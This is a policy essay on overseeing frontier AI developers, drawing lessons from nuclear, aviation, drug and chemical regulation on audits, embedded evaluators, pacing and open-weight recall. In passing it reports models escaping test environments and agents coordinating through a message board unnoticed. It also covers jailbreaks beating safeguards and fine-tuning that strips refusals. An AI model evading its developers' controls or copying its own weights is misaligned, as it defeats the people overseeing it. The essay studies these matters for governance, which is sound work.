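A company lawyer could argue that only new training modifies the model, so the other three wouldn't trigger a report under Californian law. The European code is better on this point because it lists further training, additional tools and more computation when the model is used as examples of changes that can require an updated Model Report. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the update before releasing the changed model.

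Much of the nuclear test could apply to all four. A developer can ask whether a new tool allows a kind of accident that its last risk assessment didn't cover, without having to estimate probabilities. It can't easily tell whether the tool causes "more than a minimal increase" in the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody knows what the chance was before.

Under the test about methods, almost every major release would count as a departure, because developers have to keep replacing their evaluations as new models get full marks on the old ones. They could still follow the NRC staff's advice and also run the new evaluation on the previous model. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a worse result comes from a more dangerous model or a harder evaluation.

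### Could a number decide?

If a change at an American chemical plant might be expected to double or halve the distance that a worst-case release would travel, the owner must revise the plant's offsite consequence analysis (OCA) within six months, according to the EPA's *When to Revise OCA*.

Anthropic tried something similar in its 2024 policy. It promised a full assessment once a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold since the last one, or after six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better methods. If better methods are worth a factor of 2.8 a year, as in the estimate by Epoch AI, and developers also use four times as much computation each year, effective compute grows by a factor of about 11 a year. The time needed for a fourfold increase is then:

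ln 4 / ln 11.3 ≈ 0.57 years

That is about seven months, so a developer that releases a new model every 13 weeks would reach the trigger at roughly every second or third release. The number is useful because the company can't dispute it much. But it doesn't measure changes such as new tools and wider access, so it would have to be one trigger among several.

### Small changes add up

A firm can pass every check on individual changes and still end up with a much more dangerous plant. Suppose a developer updates a model weekly, each update raises the risk by 5%, and everyone agrees that 5% is minimal. After a year the risk has grown by:

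1.05⁵² ≈ 12.6

The nuclear rule doesn't fully prevent this, because it compares each change with a safety analysis that already includes the earlier changes.

Something like this happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. An early version of its new flight-control function could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but the safety analysis it had given the FAA still showed the old figure.

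Regular reviews are the remedy for this, which is a better reason to have them than keeping up with new models. A yearly review of an AI model should compare it with the version that last had a full assessment, not just with last week's. The state laws don't require this comparison, only a review of the framework, whose wording could stay the same while the models it covers changed completely.

### Can developers slow down instead?

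If reviews can't keep up with the models, developers could release or train models more slowly. Staff at several leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for the ability to pace development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic's endorsement, in which the company said that society needs time to prepare.

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research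 to make AI more capable.

In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded with *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, which modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. On that estimate, Anthropic gives up two or three weeks of training time for each day of postponement. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers keep working on better methods during the delay and its competitors haven't stopped.

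That estimate doesn't show whether the delay is worthwhile. Six weeks is useful for repairing security before a training run starts, even if the dangerous capability arrives almost as soon as it would have without the delay. The safety benefit depends on how much Anthropic repairs in those weeks, which outsiders can't judge from the length of the delay.

The 14-day wait is closer to an industrial practice. Before starting up a new or significantly modified facility, American offshore operators must complete a safety review confirming that the equipment matches its specifications, staff are trained and emergency procedures are ready. The offshore rule specifies these checks, whereas a waiting period helps only if someone uses the time.

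Two weeks is long enough for many tests. The British institute's network attacks took hours or days, and METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. But some problems take much longer to find. Anthropic took about seven months to discover the Claude Opus 4.6 intrusion. A developer would therefore have to keep checking after the two-week wait, and be willing to withdraw the model from research if it found a problem.

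### Fast review or thorough review?

A regulator that demanded a complete new analysis for every release would probably get poor analyses, because engineers under pressure tend to copy the last report and change the dates. Long intervals don't guarantee thorough reviews either. The American offshore regulator, BSEE (2024), found that the audits done every three years rarely covered some well operations, including permanently sealing wells, even though the rules applied to those operations too.

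Skilled reviewers are also scarce. Latham & Watkins expects that few candidates for Illinois's yearly audits will at first combine AI safety expertise, formal audit experience and financial independence from the developers. Auditors would have to cover about four main models in each report on a company like OpenAI.

One way to save effort is to review the company, which changes slowly, separately from its models, which change quickly. In an invented example, a thorough review takes 100 working days, of which 70 go on the company's security, monitoring and management and 30 on the model itself. Repeating the whole review for four models a year takes 400 days. Reviewing the company once and each model separately takes:

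70 + 4 × 30 = 190 days

This does save work, but the two parts aren't independent. A stronger model can make an unchanged safeguard inadequate, just as larger reactors in the 1960s made regulators doubt containment buildings they had previously trusted. Cyber test results jumped during 2026, so a company that had reviewed its internal network that summer and found it strong enough to contain its models would have needed to review it again in the autumn, even though the network hadn't changed.

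The yearly review of the company should record what each safeguard assumes about the models, for example that none of them can escape from a certain kind of isolated test system. Before each new model gets access to anything, the developer can test those assumptions and repeat the full review only where one fails. An official could check the list of assumptions in an afternoon.

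## What follows when a few firms also produce the science of the hazard?

That official would be checking a list the developer had written, and the developer's researchers would know best which assumptions were weak. The few companies that train frontier models also own them, hold most of the data on how the models behave and employ many of the people who can interpret that data.

A government can closely supervise an industry of only a few firms. But firms that produce most of the evidence about a hazard also influence which results count as dangerous, and officials who rely on them for explanations may come to see the hazard as the firms do. In the extreme case, known as regulatory capture, a regulator serves the industry it should control.

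If a government posted 20 specialists at each of six developers and spent $500,000 a year on each specialist, the programme would cost $60 million a year, or $10 million per developer. That $10 million is 2% of the revenue at which the state laws impose their full duties. American nuclear operators already pay their regulator more than $5 million a year for each reactor. Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than ensuring that the specialists can form their own view of what they see. Nuclear power and aviation offer several lessons about that.

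### The promoter controlled the research

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had a legal duty both to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The conflict between these duties affected the AEC's science as well as its permits. The AEC ran its own laboratories, so it had experts who didn't work for power companies. But the division that developed new reactors controlled the safety research budget. That division's priority was the breeder reactor, while companies were mostly building water-cooled ones.

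In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a water-cooled reactor. Most of the water escaped through the broken pipe without cooling the core. The model was too crude to prove that a full-size reactor would behave the same way, but regulators were by then relying on emergency cooling to protect the containment building. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued interim rules and, starting in 1972, held public hearings on them that produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Several scientists from the AEC's own laboratories testified that the evidence didn't justify the rules. The agency then lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the fuel's metal cladding in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F.

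When Congress split the AEC soon afterwards, it gave the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission a research office of its own and moved reactor development to another agency.

The AEC had enough expertise, but managers who wanted to build reactors decided which safety questions got money. An AI company's managers have similar power over its safety researchers. A regulator that can't pay for its own research has to wait for the company to investigate the questions that are awkward for it.

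### Inspectors with desks at the power station

The NRC began posting full-time inspectors at nuclear power stations in the late 1970s, and after Three Mile Island it extended the programme to every site. The operator must give these resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access that its regular employees have, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. The inspectors work for the government, which limits how long each one stays at a site so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

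On-site inspectors can still miss a large problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear station in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at the site had known of some symptoms, such as filters that kept clogging with rust, but hadn't realised what they meant. The NRC had wanted the reactor to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to wait until February after the company argued that this was safe. The company later admitted that employees had misled the NRC, and paid $28 million.

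The inspectors had enough access to see the rust, but not enough information to know where it came from. The OpenAI team that noticed agents using a message board in May 2026 had the same difficulty, even though its members were employees.

### Operators who review one another

An incident at Davis-Besse had also given warning of the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, the same mistake the Three Mile Island crew made 18 months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power, and its crew recovered. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to send operators new instructions, but it had not sent them by the time of the accident.

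American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, partly to stop this from happening again. INPO circulates lessons from incidents, and about every two years it sends a team that includes staff from other companies to review each station. These reviewers know how a control room works and can recognise careless maintenance records. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages candour but prevents the public from judging them.

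INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom nuclear station achieved much more once a regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the station for years with little effect before the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. While it was closed, INPO sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the top executives left.

AI developers would find this system harder to copy. In the 1980s, American nuclear operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a company lost little by helping another. AI companies compete for the same customers. Cotra reports that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very difficult, socially and legally, and that researchers mostly learn about other companies' safety work from what those companies publish. Those publications often leave out practical details needed to repeat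 the work.

### When Boeing's staff acted for the FAA

The large airliner industry is about as concentrated as frontier AI, with only one major manufacturer in the United States. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but for the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and managed them. The Boeing unit that did this work had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw it.

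Delegation works well enough for a routine question, such as whether a seat can take the required load. On the 737 MAX, the FAA also delegated to Boeing the safety assessment of the new flight-control function involved in both crashes. Officials would have needed to understand the function to know that it deserved closer attention, but they had learned about it from Boeing, whose safety analysis was out of date.

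Boeing's engineers knew more about the function than the FAA did, but they reported to managers who wanted the aircraft certified quickly. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had experienced undue pressure. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA a say in which employees do this work, made it illegal to interfere with them, and limited what the FAA can delegate on new safety-critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers still do most of the checking, so their expertise is still used for familiar questions, but officials must examine new ones themselves.

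With a frontier model, unfortunately, most of the important questions are new.

### Outsiders inside the AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company computers and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so outsiders should examine it and share their reasoned conclusions.

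Anthropic has likened the METR team to the examiners who work inside large banks. But a bank can't ask a government examiner to leave, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those staff. METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic over whether the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic. The dependence on consent is a stronger objection, because an evaluator who could lose access has a reason to be tactful, and readers can't tell how much that affects a report.

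METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how redaction can leave the public with a more reassuring account than the private one. The assessment ran between August and October, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its report gave a central estimate just below two and treated a higher figure as plausible. METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. "Not yet two" fits the estimate, but it sounds more reassuring than "roughly two", which METR suggested would have told readers more.

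METR could publish its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. That right is valuable because it lets METR tell readers which conclusions they are taking on trust.

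In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. The programme in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, has four assessors with narrower assignments:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is sending six people for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls, and check whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the plan).
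- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms and welcomes the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

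Transluce acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve Transluce's team and pays only for computing and equipment. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. This limit on publication is a serious gap because the most capable models may be among those the public never hears about.

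| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal rule | Company's consent | Company's consent | Company's consent |
| Length of stay | Years | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Same as regular employees | Similar to internal risk assessors | Agreed models, records and staff | A few models, selected tests and records |
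| Company's control over publication | No veto | Redactions in set categories | May request redactions of confidential material | May request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object most to the limits on talking to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Assessors also can't read the internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics have the stronger argument, because a worried employee is often the only person who knows which record an outsider should ask for.

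Government institutes depend less on the companies. Britain's AISI is publicly funded and built the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, so it can produce evidence that no developer chose to collect. But it mostly tests models that developers agree to share. The European Commission is unusual among the bodies checking frontier models because it can legally demand access.

### Following a plan and having a good one

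Illinois has chosen yearly audits by independent firms, starting in 2028. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own published framework. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether the safeguards are adequate or what the model can do.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give each new model 20 hacking tasks, with an hour for each, and to strengthen its safeguards if the model solves more than ten. The model solves eight. The auditor confirms from the logs that the developer ran all 20 tasks for the full hour, and concludes that it complied completely. With 15 hours per task, the same model might have solved 18. To judge whether the plan was good enough, the auditor would have to ask how long a real attacker would let the model work, but the framework doesn't require the auditor to ask this.

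Under the Illinois law, the developer writes both the safety standard and the reports that an auditor checks against it. Financial auditors don't face quite this problem, because companies don't write their own accounting standards.

Even a compliance audit requires promises that somebody can check. NYU Stern gives the example of a developer that says it "may also" seek outside advice, which would remain true if it never sought any. An audit would still catch a skipped test or a promised safeguard that was never put in place.

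Other states considered similar audits and dropped them. Governor Newsom vetoed California's 2024 bill, which included third-party audits. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual compliance audits for the successor bill, according to its analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The audits would have started in 2030 to give the new profession of AI auditor time to grow. Another clause would have made developers disclose how much access outside assessors had before release, whether the assessors were independent and what limits the developer had placed on them. The final act doesn't require audits, only an account of how far third-party evaluators took part. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation in which industry had heavy influence, according to NYU Stern.

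Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the Illinois bill, but trade groups told legislators that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. This is a good argument against asking auditors to certify that a model is safe, but a weaker one against asking them to check whether a company did what it promised, especially with more than a year to prepare.

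California has since passed two laws about auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state recognise private bodies that certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Neither original bill required frontier developers to undergo an audit. Rules for auditors can improve audits, but a developer can still decline to have one.

### How much would an auditor have to see?

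*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how far outsiders can rely on an audit's conclusions. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues considered this the best current practice in January 2026, and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. The second level, which they recommend as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the whole organisation.

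The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. To do that, they would need to confirm that the company had shown them every relevant model and record, and nobody has worked out how. METR's access at Anthropic seems to be moving towards the second level, while Transluce's six weeks with selected tests look closer to the first.

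Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and inspect model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records. They would protect secrets by, for example, showing certain material only to a few auditors on the company's premises. Auditors would also choose their own tests instead of validating the company's, which would address the one-hour limit in the hacking example. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse if one of them failed.

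They also want standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor. In an invented example, a weak framework has a 30% chance of satisfying any one auditor, and five auditors judge it independently. If the company can consult all five and publish only the best result, its chance of getting at least one pass is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

Other safeguards include disclosing financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a public-interest body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. The proposal's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work from it, though several of the safeguards would also restrict those organisations.

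Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare a company with industry best practice as well as with its own policies. When a field has only a few firms, best practice is largely what they already do. An auditor could therefore find that a developer matched all its competitors without learning whether any of them was safe.

### Don't the developers know best?

The argument for letting developers write their own plans still holds despite much of this. Developers see a new model months before anyone else, know how they trained it and can change it. An outsider writing the plan would first have to ask them how everything worked. Even METR, with unusual access, needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the internal numbers meant. If officials with less knowledge wrote a detailed plan, safety staff might spend their time on the wrong hazards.

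The developer's knowledge of how its model works is a strong reason for it to write the first draft, but doesn't show that it should also judge the result. That judgment involves deciding how much danger other people should accept for the sake of a faster release, and the company has a financial interest in the answer. Cotra points out that outside scientists would also suffer from a catastrophe but have much less to gain from speed, so they would probably weigh the danger against the speed differently.

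Developers also know less than the argument assumes. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, worked out the agents' main motive in the Hugging Face attack. They could do so because they had access to the records, which suggests that part of the companies' advantage comes from having the evidence and would shrink if they shared it.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence partly so that other scientists can notice when an evaluator has been too friendly to a company. This would apply to METR as well. If McCandlish is right that publishing some details would help competitors go faster, a government inspector could still examine the same evidence under a legal duty to keep it secret. The inspector could then order the company to run a test it hadn't chosen itself.

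## What can a plan do about hazards that leave the operator's control?

An inspector's order can change only what the company still controls. A chlorine works controls its hazard because it owns the tank that keeps the chlorine in one known place, the valve that lets staff stop the flow, and the fence that keeps out people who might tamper with either. If an inspector finds a worn hose on Monday, the works can stop filling tankers that day. Nearly everything in its safety plan is an instruction to its own staff about its own equipment.

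An AI hazard can leave the developer's control in four ways: customers misuse the model, the developer publishes the weights, somebody steals them, or the model acts outside its test environment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that deployed models are hard to protect from misuse and that dangerous abilities can spread quickly from one developer to many others.

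### Four ways out

When a customer uses a hosted model, the model stays on computers that the developer owns or rents. The customer only sends requests and receives answers. The developer can screen both, block the account, retrain the model or withdraw it. But the developer can't take back an answer, so a customer who has already received working attack code still has it after the developer blocks the account.

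A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model on a known date. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the Chinese company Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service, on 23 October 2026, and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Before releasing them, Moonshot could still watch for misuse and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that once the weights are out, a developer permanently loses the ability to detect misuse, improve safeguards, choose who has access or withdraw the model.

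A thief who copies the weights gets the same freedom, but probably shares it with fewer people. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the weights to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, which gives staff a chance to notice it. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025, but like a valve, they are useless once the contents have escaped.

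In the containment incidents of 2026, the models mostly ran on systems that their developers could have shut down, but the developers didn't notice what was happening in time. Stopping a model doesn't repair another company's servers or cancel stolen passwords. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, the developer would be in the same position as if the weights had been stolen.

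| Route | What the developer can still do | When that control ends |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Monitor, block accounts, patch, withdraw | For each harmful answer, when the customer receives it |
| Published weights | Publish a safer version and hope people switch | When someone downloads the weights |
| Stolen weights | Close the security hole, warn the authorities | When the copy is complete, perhaps before anyone notices |
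| Model acting outside its test | Stop the model, warn the victims | For each outside system, when the model changes it or takes data; for the model itself, if it copies its weights elsewhere |

### Products that leave the factory

Companies also sell dangerous products to people they can't supervise, and governments regulate those products by means other than site plans. A drug company, for example, loses control of every pill it sells. Approval before sale keeps many dangerous drugs off the market, but clinical trials are too small to reveal rare side effects. By the rule of three, if none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the risk could still be as high as one in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could be harmed. American drug makers must therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, and they have 15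 days to tell the FDA about any that are serious and unexpected.

Pesticide makers must register each product with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves the label. The label is legally binding, so a farmer who sprays more than it allows breaks federal law. Only trained and certified people, or those they supervise, may apply the most dangerous products. The EPA can also end a product's use. In August 2024 it issued an emergency suspension of the weedkiller DCPA, its first in almost 40 years, because exposure during pregnancy could harm the baby. The EPA had demanded the crucial study in 2013, but the manufacturer didn't deliver it until 2022. A regulator that depends on the firm for evidence can therefore be slow to withdraw a product.

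Aircraft regulators can order every owner of a particular aircraft type to inspect or repair it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 similar aircraft until airlines had inspected them. The order worked because each aircraft has a serial number and a registered owner, and airliners are difficult to fly undetected.

These regimes can work after a product leaves the manufacturer's control, as long as somebody can find the product or its users. They work better if the product wears out or gets used up. A hosted AI model meets the first condition better than any drug or aircraft, because the developer can change or withdraw it for all customers at once. An open-weight model meets it worse than any drug or aircraft, and its file never wears out.

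### A bottle and a file

When the poisonous medicine of 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, began to kill people, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the bottles, according to *Certified Safe*. Suppose instead that a developer publishes a model and then discovers that it gives expert help with a biological weapon. The steps of a recall would compare as follows:

1. **Noticing the harm.** Doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, and a laboratory found the poison in the medicine. The developer of a downloaded model sees none of the conversations, and a victim may have no way of knowing that a model was involved, let alone which one.
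2. **Identifying the product.** Every bottle had the same name, and a modern one would also have a batch number. Software can recognise an exact copy of a model by a digital fingerprint, but anyone who retrains the model slightly gives it a different fingerprint.
3. **Stopping the supply.** The manufacturer can stop shipping, and the developer can delete its file. This step works well in both cases.
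4. **Tracing what has already gone out.** The manufacturer had sent out 633 crates, and inspectors could follow its sales records to pharmacies and then to patients. A website may keep a log of downloads, but it has no record of what people did with their copies.
5. **Getting it back.** Inspectors recovered 234 of the 240 gallons produced. People had drunk most of the rest. The developer can only ask people to delete the model.

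In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and it was soon all over the internet, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports. Little harm came of it, and nobody had shown that the model was especially dangerous, but a dangerous model would have spread the same way.

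Advance notice can make a withdrawal less effective by giving users time to copy the models. The model-sharing site Civitai announced that it would ban models that imitate real people, some of which had been used to make pornography without those people's consent. Users organised an archive before the ban took effect and moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

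The 1937 inspectors recovered 97.5% of the medicine, which was enough to end the disaster because the missing bottles couldn't produce more. Suppose 100 people have downloaded a dangerous model, and each independently has a 97.5% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that every copy disappears is:

0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8%

Once a model has been downloaded 1,000 times, the chance that every copy will be deleted is practically zero, and anyone who keeps one can make more. People who want the model for harmful purposes are also the least likely to delete it.

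Removing a model from the main websites still has some value because it stops casual users from coming across it. The largest models need about a terabyte of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent machines from a company that could refuse to run the model. But rental is cheap and many companies offer it. In the tests described in July 2026, AISI estimated that a long simulated network attack with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

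### Can safeguards travel with the model?

If nobody can recall an open-weight model, its safeguards have to withstand people who want to remove them. The maker of the painkiller OxyContin tried something similar in 2010, when it made the tablets harder to crush and inject. Abuse of the drug fell, but some users switched to heroin.

AI researchers have made less progress. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to comply. According to the November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fewer than 100 training examples can undo even techniques meant to resist such retraining. Filters that check a hosted model's answers are separate programs, so a person running the model privately can leave them out.

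Another approach is to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that this may not be enough for a capable model, because a user can supply the missing knowledge in the request. For example, a model that never learned how a certain virus spreads could read a scientific paper about it. The framework also describes encryption that would let a model run only with an authorised key. This would restore some of the developer's control, but nobody has demonstrated such encryption on a frontier model.

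*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, and that the practical goal is to make harmful retraining burdensome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most people lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards, so this could still help, although the people who worry safety planners most have both.

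### How far behind are open-weight models?

The most capable models are still closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Open-weight models reach the same test scores some months later, and several groups have measured the delay.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models on an index that combines many tests of general ability. For each important open-weight model, the lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

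Epoch AI compared hacking ability alone. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind its October estimate in *The Epoch Brief*. The leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). Some scores rest on only a few tests, so a gap of a few points may not mean much.

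| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo, the leading American model | 177 days |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |

The estimates don't conflict, because they cover different abilities and dates. Epoch made its comparison before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the model performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was released in June. That is a lag of about five months for hacking, compared with two months for general ability when the weights came out.

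All these figures are measured from when a closed model becomes available. Developers have their models for some time before that, so if they tell somebody, the world has more warning than these figures show.

### What one company's restraint achieves

A chlorine plant that follows its safety plan protects its neighbours regardless of what other chemical companies do, but even if an AI developer follows its plan perfectly, the same danger can still come from another developer.

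In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In August Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of tests. The paper comes from Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, but AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of other open-weight models.

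By restricting Mythos, Anthropic therefore gave defenders about four months, which is long enough to repair a lot of software. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published in June, goes too far in arguing that the progress of open-weight models made the dispute over the restriction pointless. But withholding the model would have achieved very little if defenders had done nothing with the time.

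A frontier AI framework covers only the models of the company that wrote it, so a promise to withhold a dangerous model mostly just delays the hazard. The promise can also weaken when rivals don't make it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This allowance came with conditions and has some logic, since a safeguard prevents less harm when attackers can use another model. But it also lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the others.

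### The case for models nobody can withdraw

Open-weight models have benefits, and AISI, which warns about their risks, relies on them for some of its research. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. A small firm can adapt one to its own work and pay only for computing. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, cost about $6 per task in AISI's tests, compared with about $15 for a comparable closed model, on tasks that both solved reliably. Researchers can also examine the weights to learn how a model works, and developers of closed models often adopt techniques that open-model developers invent.

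Another benefit is that the provider can't change the model or take it away, whereas a company that builds a product on a hosted model may find that the model behaves differently or is gone. The same permanence makes recall impossible, so a law can't keep the benefit for a hospital while removing it for an attacker.

A developer can host a new model first and publish the weights later, which gives up only a few months of the benefit of open weights. Most hospitals and small firms don't need the newest model. The delay has to be long enough to reveal problems, though. Moonshot's 12-day delay would be enough to catch an obvious fault, but Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its intrusions.

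### More to decide before release

Once recall is impossible, mistakes before release cost much more. In an invented example, a model has a 1% chance each month of contributing to a serious attack. If the developer hosts it, notices the danger after two months and withdraws it, the total risk is about 2%. If the weights are public and people use the model for two years, the risk is:

1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21%

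To bring that back down to 2%, the monthly risk would have to be about twelve times lower. Defenders would probably adapt during the two years, so the true difference might be smaller, but it is large enough to justify stricter tests before publication.

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, those tests should also cover the version a skilled attacker could make by training away the refusals and attaching better tools. If that version is too dangerous, a later patch won't fix the copies people have already downloaded. A developer that hosts its model can test it with the safeguards on, because customers will use it that way.

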